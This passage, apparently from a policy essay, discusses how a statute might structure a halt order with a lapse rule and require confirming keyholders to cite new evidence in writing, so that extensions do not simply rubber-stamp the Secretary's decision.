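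A lapse rule avoids that problem, because the halt ends if the keyholders do nothing, but they could still approve an extension without thinking it through. The best protection against routine approval is to give the confirming keyholders something the first official did not have, such as the company's reply, their own analysts' reading of the logs, or a test run since the halt began. The statute could require each of them to name that new evidence in writing, because a keyholder who had none would simply be relying on the Secretary's decision.
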